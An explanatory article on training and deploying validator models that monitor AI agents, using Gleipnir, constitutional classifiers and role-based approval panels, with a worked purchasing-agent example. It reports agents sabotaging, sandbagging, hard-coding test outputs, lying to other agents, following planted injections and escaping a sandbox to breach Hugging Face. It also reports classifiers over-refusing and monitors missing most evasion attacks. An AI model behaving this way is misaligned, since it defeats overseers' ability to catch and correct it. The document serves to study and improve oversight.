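# Using separately trained validator models to audit other AI agents

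## What is a separately trained validator model?

A validator model is an AI model that checks the work of another AI system. It reads what that system did or produced and returns a verdict or a score for how likely it is that something is wrong. A separately trained validator is one that developers trained for checking, separately from the system it checks. Researchers also call these models monitors, verifiers, graders or judges, though they don't always use the terms consistently.

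Much of the current interest concerns agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a database or an email account, and acting on the results. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines agents more broadly, as anything automated that perceives its surroundings, reacts to them and works towards goals. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) treats being agentic as a matter of degree. A purchasing system that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions without anyone approving the steps in between ranks high on its scale, while a classifier that scores an application for a human to decide ranks low.

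Each agent run leaves a record, called its trajectory, of the messages, tool calls and tool outputs. The trajectory is distinct from the result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message reports a booked flight. A validator that read only that message could not determine whether the database contains a reservation.

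Validators are similar to two other kinds of checker, deterministic checks and general monitors. A deterministic check is ordinary code that gives the same verdict on the same input, such as a unit test or a rule for matching invoices. Anthropic lists speed, low cost and reproducibility among the strengths of such code, and brittleness as its main weakness, because it fails valid answers that come in an unexpected form. A general monitor is one model, usually a large general-purpose one with written instructions, that judges every kind of case. It can handle open-ended work, but it costs more than code, can give different verdicts on the same input, and needs calibration against human graders.

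*Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (Ferrao and Kumar, 2026) describes Gleipnir, a pair of small models trained only to monitor agents, which makes them validators in the strict sense. Gleipnir takes a description of harmful behaviour followed by a trajectory, and outputs the probability that the trajectory is harmful, without an explanation.

### A purchasing agent and its checks

Ghanem and Al-Bander center their analysis on a procurement agent that does three-way matching, which means comparing the purchase order (what the company agreed to buy), the invoice and the delivery receipt. If the agent also emails suppliers and writes the scripts that send payments, it produces several different kinds of output to check.

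Suppose the company orders 40 pumps at £200 each. The delivery receipt lists 36, the supplier invoices for 40, and the agent marks the invoice as matched. Code can catch this error without a model by comparing the quantities and returning a mismatch of four pumps, worth £800.

The invoice also carries a note saying that the missing four went to another site and asking for approval in full. Code can't judge that well. A validator reads the note together with the order and the agent's next step, and might return a score of 0.9 with the reason that the agent treated a supplier's claim as its employer's approval. A note worded as a command to the agent would be a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in an agent's input to redirect the agent.

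A validator for code then reads the payment script beside the list of approved invoices and returns "faulty", because after a time-out the script sends the payment again without checking whether the first one went through. Another validator reads the draft email to the supplier, the recipient and the files the agent had open, and flags a sentence that reveals a competitor's prices. At the end of the month, another validator can read the whole trajectory and may find a pattern that no single step shows, such as one large payment split into two that each fall just under the limit for a manager's signature.

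Developers disagree about how much of the trajectory a validator should see. The checker described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reads only the user's messages and the tool calls of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic removed the agent's own prose so that the agent could not persuade the checker to make a bad decision, and removed tool outputs because they can contain hostile text. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reads the full conversation, including the agent's private reasoning, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Under Anthropic's design, a validator for the purchasing agent would never see the supplier's note, so the note could not mislead it, but the validator also could not tell where the agent found the bank account number.

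### Detection rate, false-positive rate and AUROC

When a validator returns a score, someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. This choice affects both the detection rate, which is the share of faulty cases that the validator flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 payments, of which 20 are faulty (a base rate of 2%).

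| Threshold | Faulty payments flagged (of 20) | Detection rate | Harmless payments flagged (of 980) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 50% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 80% | 49 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 19 | 95% | 196 | 20% |

Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. At the middle threshold, the false-positive rate is 5%, but only 16 of the 65 flagged payments, about one in four, are faulty, because harmless payments are far more common than faulty ones.

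AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the scores without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The 1,000 payments contain 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of one faulty and one harmless payment, and an AUROC of 0.95 means that the validator ranks about 18,600 of them correctly. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC also counts performance at thresholds nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all harmless payments, so Ferrao and Kumar report a partial version that covers only false-positive rates up to 20%.

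In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) prompted general models to audit agent trajectories that human reviewers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already labelled. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a benchmark task) and around 80% of the sandbagging (hiding an ability).

### Self-review, a second copy, and a model trained apart

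When people talk about "AI checking AI", they often don't distinguish between an agent that reviews its own work, a second copy of the same model that reviews it, and a model trained separately to review it, though the differences are measurable.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for real software issues and then rate from 0 to 10 how correct the patches were. The ratings were compared with test suite results. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when it did so in the next turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 when it did so in the same response that produced the patch. The drop came mainly from inflated ratings for incorrect patches. The bias appeared when the patch was in the conversation as the model's own earlier turn, but telling a model that it had written the patch did not by itself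 produce the bias. This is a reason not to rely only on asking the purchasing agent, at the end of each run, to check that the payment was correct.

A second copy in a fresh conversation avoids that trap. It can also do better than the original because, as *VeriHarness* (2026) explains, it has finished work to check and a narrower job, it can look up one disputed figure instead of solving the whole task, and it can use a list of checks learned from earlier failures. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) adds that OpenAI optimised its coding agent, Codex, to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle, whereas a separate reviewer only has to decide whether to approve the action.

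A copy of a model in a fresh conversation still has the same weights, so it may well share the original's blind spots. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared self-checking, checking within a model family and checking across families in 37 models. It measured how much more often an answer was right once the checker had accepted it. The gain was smallest for self-checking and largest across families. The study covered answers to puzzles, mathematics and factual questions, and did not test the auditing of agents.

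A model can also be trained for checking without being trained separately from the agent. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a borderline case, a code reviewer that was trained specifically for review but is the same underlying model as the code-writing agent, with a different task. Gleipnir is clearly a separately trained validator. The checkers that now approve actions in Claude Code and Codex are general-purpose models working from instructions, at least in the versions their makers documented in spring 2026, so their results are evidence about general monitors.

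### Checking before an action and auditing afterwards

A validator that runs before an action can block it. In the purchasing example, it would check the finished payment script before anything is sent to the bank. The agent has to wait for each check, so the validator must be fast. The smaller Gleipnir model scores a typical trajectory in about 48 milliseconds on a data-centre processor. False positives are also a problem here, because each one stops legitimate work.

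Claude Code's auto mode uses a two-stage checker. File reads and edits inside the project skip it. Other actions go to a fast filter told to err towards blocking, and anything it flags goes to a slower second stage that reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, it raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a human takes over.

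Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, a restricted environment, so they don't go to its reviewer. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

Missing 17% is a lot, but that rate should be compared with how often the people these checks replace miss problems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where one permission request had been changed to a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

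A validator that audits an agent's work afterwards can report a duplicate payment but cannot prevent it, because the money has already gone. But it can take minutes to read the complete trajectory and reason at length. As of March 2026, OpenAI's internal monitor reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their end. Over five months it covered tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing the system.

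At those volumes, an audit needs a low false-positive rate even though it blocks nothing. One false alarm per thousand harmless runs would come to roughly 10,000 for every ten million trajectories, and people have to read them. For their code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues value a finding as the probability that it is correct times the cost it saves, minus the cost of a human checking it, minus the probability that it is wrong times the damage of a false alarm. By that formula, a flag that is right one time in four, costs £50 to check and does £20 of damage if wrong is worth £435 on a £2,000 payment but loses £40 on a £100 payment. The sensible threshold for flagging a payment therefore depends on how much is at stake.

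A check can also fall between the two timings. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a suspected breach of a critical security boundary pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The pause would not recover a payment already sent, but it would hold those still in the queue.

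### Why the idea is current

Agents now produce more than people can read. OpenAI's code reviewer was handling over 100,000 outside code submissions a day in October 2025. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ferrao and Kumar note that OpenAI had monitors that would have warned its security staff more than a day before the break-in, but the company was not running them on those tests. METR's investigators then had to examine about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. Hall and Thompson recount that the investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of this material and warned that the agents doing the analysis were often unreliable.

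A more ambitious scheme, described in the trade press, has several validators vote. In SiliconANGLE's *Why agentic AI governance is falling short* (1 May 2026), the industry analyst Jason Bloomberg argued that human approval fails because people cannot keep pace with agents and stop scrutinising a system that has worked a hundred times. He proposed several validators built on different language models, preferably from different vendors, each looking for reasons a decision is wrong. They would work at different layers. For a payment, one would test whether the file is well formed, another whether the invoice makes sense, another whether the script runs properly in production, and another whether the supplier will end up with the right amount. The agent would proceed only if enough of them agreed.

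How many approvals count as "enough" matters a lot. Suppose three validators each detect 80% of faulty payments and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent, which is an optimistic assumption. If all three must approve, the panel stops 99% of faulty payments but also 14% of harmless ones. If only two must approve, it stops about 90% of faulty payments and 0.7% of harmless ones.

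Bloomberg's follow-up on 17 May, SiliconANGLE's *Eval engineering* (2026), described the scheme as mostly "on the drawing board". Only a few vendors had built validators, at varying levels of maturity, and those he interviewed found that running them on live agent work was too slow and too expensive. Several had fallen back on checking a sample of the traffic or only its riskiest part, often after the fact. Galileo AI had instead built Luna, a small model specifically for evaluation, which made checking all the traffic cheap enough to be practical.

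## How is a validator trained, and what does the training add?

Developers usually start with a general language model, show it many examples together with the verdicts they want, and adjust its weights until its own verdicts come close to those. Gleipnir, which Ferrao and Kumar released in November 2026, is a good example to follow step by step because they published the code, the finished weights and the training targets. It also audits agents, whereas much of the work on trained validators concerns content filters or answer checkers such as CompassVerifier.

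### The Gleipnir recipe

The starting material is 8,688 agent trajectories from an earlier project. Half are harmless. In the other half, an agent does something harmful alongside its assigned work, such as adding a covert side effect to the code a user asked for. Each trajectory has a harmful or harmless label from its source dataset.

A larger model, the teacher, then classifies every trajectory. The teacher is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It receives a written specification of misbehaviour, about 945 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and outputs a single token, 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. A language model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. Ferrao and Kumar record how the probability divides between 1 and 0, and call the share that goes to 1 *p*. A clearly harmful trajectory might get a *p* of 0.97 and a doubtful one 0.55.

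Ferrao and Kumar then use the dataset labels to check the teacher. They drop any harmless trajectory to which the teacher gives a *p* of 0.5 or more, and any harmful one to which it gives less than 0.5. This removes 852 trajectories, about one in ten, and leaves 7,836. They don't use the labels after this step.

The last step is to train the small model, the student, to match the teacher's probability. The student reads a short instruction and the trajectory, and produces two raw numbers, z0 for the token 0 and z1 for the token 1. Its score is

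s = sigmoid(z1 − z0) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z1 − z0)),

which turns any difference between the two numbers into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss

L = −p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s).

In one example trajectory, with invented numbers, the purchasing agent splits one payment into two to stay under the manager's limit. The dataset label is "harmful" and the teacher gives p = 0.9, so the case stays in the training data. Before training, the student produces z0 = 2 and z1 = 1, so its score is sigmoid(−1) = 0.27 and the loss is 1.21. Training pushes z1 up relative to z0. When the difference reaches 2.2, the score is 0.9 and the loss is 0.33, its minimum for this case. If the score rose further to 0.99, the loss would increase to 0.47.

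If the target were the label alone, p would be 1, and the loss would keep falling as the score approached 1. Researchers call the label a hard target and the teacher's probability a soft target. A soft target records how uncertain the teacher is as well as which label it predicts. Training a small model to reproduce a larger model's outputs is called distillation.

Ferrao and Kumar trained two students from open Qwen models, one with 4 billion parameters (4B) and one with 27 billion (27B). They left the original weights unchanged and trained a small add-on for each, which took about an hour for the 4B model and four and a half hours for the 27B on one data-centre processor.

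### A recipe with written reasons

The trajectories and the main tests come from *Training deliberative monitors for black-box scheming detection* (2026), by Aditya Sinha and colleagues, whose monitors write a rationale before they give a score. As Ferrao and Kumar describe that paper's training method, the teacher (Gemini 2.5 Pro) writes four candidate assessments of each trajectory. Each one lists observations, argues first that the agent is innocent and then that it is misaligned, and ends with a conclusion and a score from 0 to 10. If the score contradicts the dataset label, the teacher rewrites the assessment with guidance from the label. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades the candidates, and only the best one enters the training set, provided its grade is above 7 out of 10.

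The student learns to reproduce that text. Some students are then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for giving well-calibrated scores and for ranking harmful trajectories above harmless ones.

A rationale gives a human auditor something to check, which a probability alone doesn't. But on the same processor, the base models that Ferrao and Kumar used took about ten times as long per trajectory when they wrote a rationale first.

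### Results on six unseen test sets

Ferrao and Kumar tested Gleipnir on 6,395 trajectories from six benchmarks that they had kept out of the training data. The benchmarks include cases where agents follow instructions planted in tool outputs, weaken the security of infrastructure code, sabotage machine-learning research, or tamper with the code that runs a model.

Their measure is the partial AUROC, or pAUROC@20 for short. Write TPR(u) for the detection rate at a false-positive rate of u. Then

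pAUROC@20 = (1 / 0.2) × ∫ TPR(u) du, with u running from 0 to 0.2.

The score is the average detection rate over the thresholds that produce at most 20% false positives. A perfect validator scores 1. Random scoring gets 0.1, because its detection rate equals its false-positive rate, which averages 10% over that range. The table gives the mean over the six benchmarks.

| Monitor | How it answers | Mean pAUROC@20 | Cost per 1,000 trajectories |
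|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | Probability of 0 or 1 | 0.618 | $0.28 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained by Sinha and colleagues | Rationale, then score | 0.684 | $0.36 |
| Gleipnir 4B | Probability of 0 or 1 | 0.770 | $0.09 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | Probability of 0 or 1 | 0.890 | $1.85 |
| Kimi K3, the teacher | Probability of 0 or 1 | 0.908 | $25.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions | Rationale, then score | 0.942 | $94.79 |
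| Gleipnir 27B | Probability of 0 or 1 | 0.951 | $0.41 |

Gleipnir 27B performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the reasoning monitors, given Gleipnir's 95% interval of 0.941 to 0.960, and it costs 229 times less. However, Opus 4.6 was no longer among the newest models by November 2026, and Ferrao and Kumar could not score several newer ones because the probabilities of their answers are not available. At a false-positive rate of 1%, which is closer to how a company would use a validator, Gleipnir 27B caught 87.4% of the harmful trajectories.

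Nearly all of the student's 0.042 lead over its teacher comes from one task, in which an agent books flights for 16 conference visitors. In the runs labeled harmful, the agent puts almost everyone on an airline that costs about twice as much as the alternatives. Without this task, the scores are 0.972 and 0.969. It isn't clear that these runs are harmful, because the user had told the agent to book whatever flights it thought best.

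### How much of this comes from training?

Training raised the 4B model's score by 0.152 and the 27B model's by 0.061. The larger model already did the job well before training, when Ferrao and Kumar just gave it the specification and read off the probability.

Gleipnir is cheap to run because it writes no text and its makers optimised the software that runs it. Training has little to do with the low price, since an untrained model of the same size would cost the same to run if it answered in the same way on the same hardware. The makers' cost estimate also assumes that the processor is never idle.

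The answer format also affects accuracy. An untrained 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.698 when Ferrao and Kumar read the probability of 0 or 1, but only 0.486 when they asked it for a whole number from 0 to 10. They suspect that a 0-to-10 score mixes up how confident the monitor is with how serious the behaviour is. In one case, reading the probabilities directly made up for the lack of training. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.839 this way untrained, and 0.831 after Sinha and colleagues trained it to write a rationale and a score. When a trained validator and a prompted one answer in different formats, a gain that appears to come from training may therefore come from the format.

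To test the soft targets, Ferrao and Kumar trained the same models on the dataset labels instead. For the 4B model, soft targets raised the mean score from 0.716 to 0.792, and all three runs with soft targets beat all three with labels. The released 4B model scores lower, at 0.770, because it uses less precise arithmetic to save money. For the 27B model, which had only one run of each kind, the scores on the six benchmarks were almost the same, at 0.904 with labels and 0.909 with soft targets, and labels did better on a separate validation set.

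One possible explanation is that a teacher has little to add when the student is already nearly as good. But size can't fully explain the result, because soft targets did help when Ferrao and Kumar trained much simpler classifiers on the internal activations of the untrained 27B model.

The evidence for two other parts of the recipe is weaker. Removing the cases where teacher and label disagree raised a 4B model's score from 0.776 to 0.788 in one run, but three runs that differed only in the order of the training data ranged from 0.777 to 0.813. The amount of data may matter less than expected. An earlier 9B version scored 0.811 after training on 996 trajectories and 0.823 after training on all 8,688, also with one run each.

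### Harder tests

In both the training data and the six benchmarks, most of the harmful runs come from agents instructed to pursue a secret harmful task alongside the real one. Gleipnir does much worse on some other kinds of misbehaviour.

In one test, 15 agent models worked on programming problems, and some runs cheated by hard-coding the expected outputs of the visible tests. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless runs on the six benchmarks, Gleipnir 27B flagged 28% of the 124 cheating runs and Gleipnir 4B flagged 2%. The teacher flagged 53%, but also 6% of the legitimate runs, compared with about 1% for Gleipnir 27B.

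Results were far better in a smaller test where the agent nearly always admitted the cheat in its code or comments. The 27B model flagged 84% of 57 cheats and the 4B model flagged 75%, with no false alarms. When Ferrao and Kumar deleted the comments, the 4B model's rate fell to 50%, so it had partly been detecting the admissions. The 27B model's rate did not fall.

In a simulated laboratory, some agents lied to persuade another agent to act against its own interests. Gleipnir 27B flagged 5 of the 30 liars, and Kimi K3 flagged 18. Training had raised the 27B model's median score for a liar from 0.055 to 0.562, but the untrained version ranked liars above honest agents about as well. So a company that adopts such a validator should use its own agents' harmless runs to set the threshold, as Ferrao and Kumar advise, though a new threshold can't fix a poor ranking.

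Attacks designed to get past monitors are even harder to catch. On 40 such attacks designed by people, Gleipnir 27B caught 20% at a false-positive rate of about 1%, and the strongest model that Ferrao and Kumar scored caught 55%. They recommend Gleipnir as a first line of defence in front of stronger monitors.

### Training from a written rule set

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented case of a validator trained from written rules. They are content filters that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results below are not evidence about auditing agents.

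Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of restricted kinds of content, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted kinds, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training then writes requests and replies in each category. Other models translate and paraphrase these examples and generate new attempts to get forbidden answers. The researchers add ordinary harmless queries and train one classifier to read requests and another to read replies. The reply classifier updates its estimate after every token, so it can stop a reply partway through.

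The permitted list matters as much as the restricted one. An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the permitted list, reset the thresholds and added more varied training data. A later version that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

The researchers also compared training with prompting. Without classifiers, 86% of a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With classifiers trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, fewer than 5% did. The researchers then tried prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the filter, with instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning, and with 32 worked examples. All three versions let more attacks through than the trained classifiers, refused more harmless traffic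 and cost more to run. This result favours training more strongly than the Gleipnir experiments at 27B do.

In the latest published version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the classifier now reads each reply together with the request, because some replies look harmless on their own. To save computing power, a probe screens all traffic first. The probe is a very small classifier that works on the guarded model's internal activations, so it is not fully separate from that model. It passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

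Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. One vulnerability is too few to estimate a precise rate. The new system refused 0.05% of real traffic, which Anthropic presents as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073%, so little of that drop comes from the new architecture.

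### What a validator inherits

A student trained to match a teacher's probabilities also learns the teacher's mistakes. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), a paper on general statistics, attributes this to the training objective, which rewards agreement with the teacher whether or not the teacher is right. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) measured the effect in particle physics classifiers. In all 30 teacher–student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same model trained without a teacher. But the distilled student also made far fewer mistakes on background events that the teacher had correctly rejected, so distillation can still be worthwhile. Nobody has published the same measurement for Gleipnir and Kimi K3.

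Gleipnir's filter prevents the student from copying the teacher's known errors by deleting those cases, so the student isn't trained on the right answers to them either. Some of the 852 deleted trajectories may have wrong labels. Others are probably harmful runs that Kimi K3 misclassified, which are the cases a student would need in order to do better than its teacher.

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper et al., 2026) identifies this problem in its own data. If a filter looks for the same things as a monitor and has the same information, it will discard the cases that both would miss. The paper's solution is to tell the filter which harmful strategy the agent was instructed to follow. The filter then only has to confirm that the agent carried out the strategy, which is much easier than discovering it. Kimi K3 was not given this information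 when it judged Gleipnir's training data.

Gleipnir's specification treats honest mistakes, bugs and incomplete work as harmless. For example, a payment script that pays a supplier twice after a time-out would count as harmless because nobody meant any harm. A company that wants to catch such errors needs a validator with a different specification.

A gap in the specification also helps explain the poor result on cheating. Of the 124 cheating runs, 69 came from one programming problem whose visible test was faulty because it accepted only one of several valid answers. The agents wrote a correct program and added the test's expected answer as a special case. The specification lists gaming a test as misbehaviour and ambiguity as an innocent explanation, but it doesn't cover faulty tests. Gleipnir 27B flagged 2 of these 69 runs, but 60% of the cheating runs on the other problems.

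Developers can fix a specification, but they usually have to retrain the validator afterwards. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe in detail which harmless uses to allow, generated new training data from the constitution and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of diverted biology requests fell by about 85%. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but gives no detection rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change let more harmful requests through. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users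 could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions.

A larger model can make some use of written rules without retraining. Ferrao and Kumar trained both students with a 133-token instruction. When they provided the full specification during scoring, the 27B model's result on the six benchmarks rose from 0.909 to 0.935, but the 4B model's did not improve.

About a quarter of Gleipnir's training trajectories are synthetic and come from STRIDE and Gloom, two methods that Storf and colleagues developed. Both start from a written definition of scheming, which is when an AI system deceives people while pursuing goals they don't share. In STRIDE, one model writes an entire trajectory, including the tool outputs, and revises it after a second model judges how realistic it looks. In Gloom, one model plays an agent with a harmful goal and another plays the environment that responds to the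 agent's tool calls.

Storf and colleagues used synthetic examples to choose instructions for general monitors, then tested those monitors on 7,500 trajectories from agents that ran real code. The monitors' ability to detect scheming carried over to these trajectories. A simple search over instructions did as well as heavy optimisation, and further optimisation overfitted the synthetic examples. The study is only indirect evidence about trained validators, because it did not train the monitors' weights.

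The other three quarters of Gleipnir's data come from coding, shell work and Linux administration. STRIDE's simulated office-software tasks are the closest match to a purchasing agent. Some of the data also differs from what the monitor receives in use. After the teacher had finished judging the training trajectories, Ferrao and Kumar discovered that about 15% of them still contained the agent's private reasoning, which Gleipnir is not supposed to rely on. Most of the test trajectories were missing even the agent's ordinary messages. The high scores on the six benchmarks are therefore based on tool calls and their results, and are weak evidence of how well Gleipnir would judge what an agent tells its user, such as a report that an invoice matched when it didn't.

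## How is the checking divided by domain, data type and task?

A company that wants to catch both accidental double payments and sabotage will probably need more than one validator. It then has to decide what each one should check.

The checking can be divided by domain, meaning professional knowledge such as law, medicine or finance. It can instead be divided by data type, with different validators for code, documents, images, tool calls or reasoning text, or by task, with each validator looking for one kind of fault, such as a false claim, a planted instruction or an unauthorised payment. The table shows which validator would be responsible for five faults of the purchasing agent under each division.

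| Fault | By domain | By data type | By task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent treats a supplier's note as approval to pay for all 40 pumps | Finance | Documents | Unauthorised payment |
| The payment script pays again after a time-out | Software | Code | Unauthorised payment |
| A draft email reveals a competitor's prices | Law | Outgoing text | Leak |
| The agent splits a payment to stay under the manager's limit | Finance | Tool calls | Unauthorised payment |
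| The agent reports that the invoice matched when it didn't | Finance | Outgoing text | False claim |

Dividing the checking by domain produces three validators, and the finance validator does most of the work. Dividing it by data type produces four, with different validators checking the supplier's note and the split payment. Dividing it by task also produces three, but the same validator now checks the faulty script and the split payment, because both move money that nobody approved.

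A domain validator can apply rules and conventions that an outsider wouldn't know, for example that splitting payments is a well-known way to evade a spending limit. A data-type validator can get its input in the right form without needing access to everything else. For code, developers can also produce training labels with little effort by running tests. A task validator has the clearest definition of a fault, which makes it easier to label examples and to set a threshold that reflects how serious a missed fault would be.

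The three divisions overlap. The code validator can't check whether the script pays the right invoices unless it also sees the list of approved ones, which is a document. The unauthorised-payment validator has to process notes, scripts and tool calls. Real designs therefore usually mix divisions by domain, data type and task.

### Domain: roles with their own data and authority

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) divides the checking of agents that manage cloud computing systems. Before such an agent changes anything, it submits the planned change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a record of what it observed and did. A panel of validators votes on the plan, and a separate gate carries out the change only if the votes satisfy a set of rules.

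Each validator has a model family, a role, read-only access to some of the system's data, and a weight that reflects its authority in the domain. The six roles are security auditor, cloud operator, database administrator, access and compliance reviewer, cost and reliability reviewer, and backup reviewer. He and Yu assigned these roles by prompting four existing language models, so their results are not evidence about specialists trained for each role.

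One of their examples shows why a role needs its own data. A database agent that is short of disk space finds a folder of backups called "active", misunderstands the name, and plans to delete the contents. The command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, but the folder holds the only backups the company could use to restore its database. A validator can recognise the danger only if it can see which backups exist.

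The size of the panel depends on a consequence score between 0 and 1:

R = 1 − (1 − max(B × P, γI, λD)) × (1 − ηU)

B is the share of the system the change affects, P is the level of privilege it requires, I is how irreversible it is, D is how sensitive the data is, and U is how much evidence is missing or out of date. The operator sets the constants γ, λ and η. For example, a payment might have B = 0.1, P = 0.5, I = 0.9, D = 0.3 and U = 0.2, with γ and λ at 1 and η at 0.5. The largest of the three risks is 0.9, and R is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. Averaging the three risks would have hidden that the payment is hard to reverse. In the tests, panels had two, four or seven members.

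To decide whether to approve a change, the system multiplies each approving validator's weight by its confidence, which is calibrated from the validator's past record, and adds up the results. The total must reach a threshold that rises with R. Rejections don't reduce the total, so validators with little relevant knowledge could outvote the one with the relevant expertise. He and Yu therefore let certain roles veto a change by rejecting it with high confidence.

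Tests of the design used 500 synthetic scenarios, including 100 set aside to calibrate the weights and thresholds. The results below come from 120 unsafe and 250 safe changes, each run five times.

| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviews its own plan | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel built on a single model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
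| Full panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Full panel without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Panel with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

Replacing the specific roles with generic ones raised unsafe approvals from about 2 to about 89 in 600 and made the panel reject five times as many safe changes. This is the most direct evidence in the study that dividing by role helps. Some of the damage may come from losing the vetoes, which belong to particular roles, but removing the vetoes alone did much less damage.

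The test also suited the roles, since He and Yu wrote both the roles and the scenarios. Some of the unsafe scenarios involve deleting the only backup, which is what the backup reviewer checks for. Hazards that nobody had anticipated would be harder to catch. The headline drop from 18.5% to 0.3% is relative to an agent reviewing its own plan, not to a separate general monitor. The single-model panel used a compact model, which may account for some of its poor result. The scenarios covered cloud operations, databases and access control, but not payments.

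The median check took 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the size of the panel, and the average cost ranged from half a cent to eight cents. These times are acceptable for a purchasing agent, though slow for a computer network.

Anthropic's chemical-weapons filter is a validator trained for one domain, but its results can't show how well a validator trained for finance or law would audit an agent.

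### Data type: outputs and the messages between agents

When several agents work together, an error can arise in one agent's work or in the message that passes that work to the next agent. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing the two separately. It represents a run as a graph in which the nodes are agents and the edges are the messages between them.

The output audit scores each agent from 0 to 1 on whether its output is correct, complete and appropriate to its role, given its input. The message audit compares what one agent sent with what the next one received. It checks the format and looks for changed values, shifts in meaning, invented additions and missing content. In both audits, a score below 0.8 counts as a failure.

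Suppose three agents share the purchasing work. The first reads the delivery receipt and reports 36 pumps, but the software that passes on its summary changes the number to 40. The second agent compares that number with the 40 pumps on the invoice and approves the invoice. Its output is right for the input it received, so it passes the output audit, and only the message audit can find the changed number.

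An algorithm then assigns responsibility to the agents in order. If an agent produces bad output from good input, the algorithm labels it a root cause. If an agent fails after an earlier agent has failed, its failure counts as inherited. A reviewer that approves bad work is labeled "negligent". However, the published algorithm also labels an agent a root cause whenever an incoming message fails the audit. In the example, it would give that label to the second agent, which did nothing wrong.

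Huang and colleagues report that their method found the root cause 70% of the time, compared with 54% to 63% for standard methods. They also tested the complete system with working agents on two benchmarks, WebArena and AgentBench. The rate of harmful actions fell from 8.2% to 0.4%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 67.3% to 71.8%. These results don't isolate the benefit of auditing messages, because the system also approves sensitive actions in advance and repairs failed steps.

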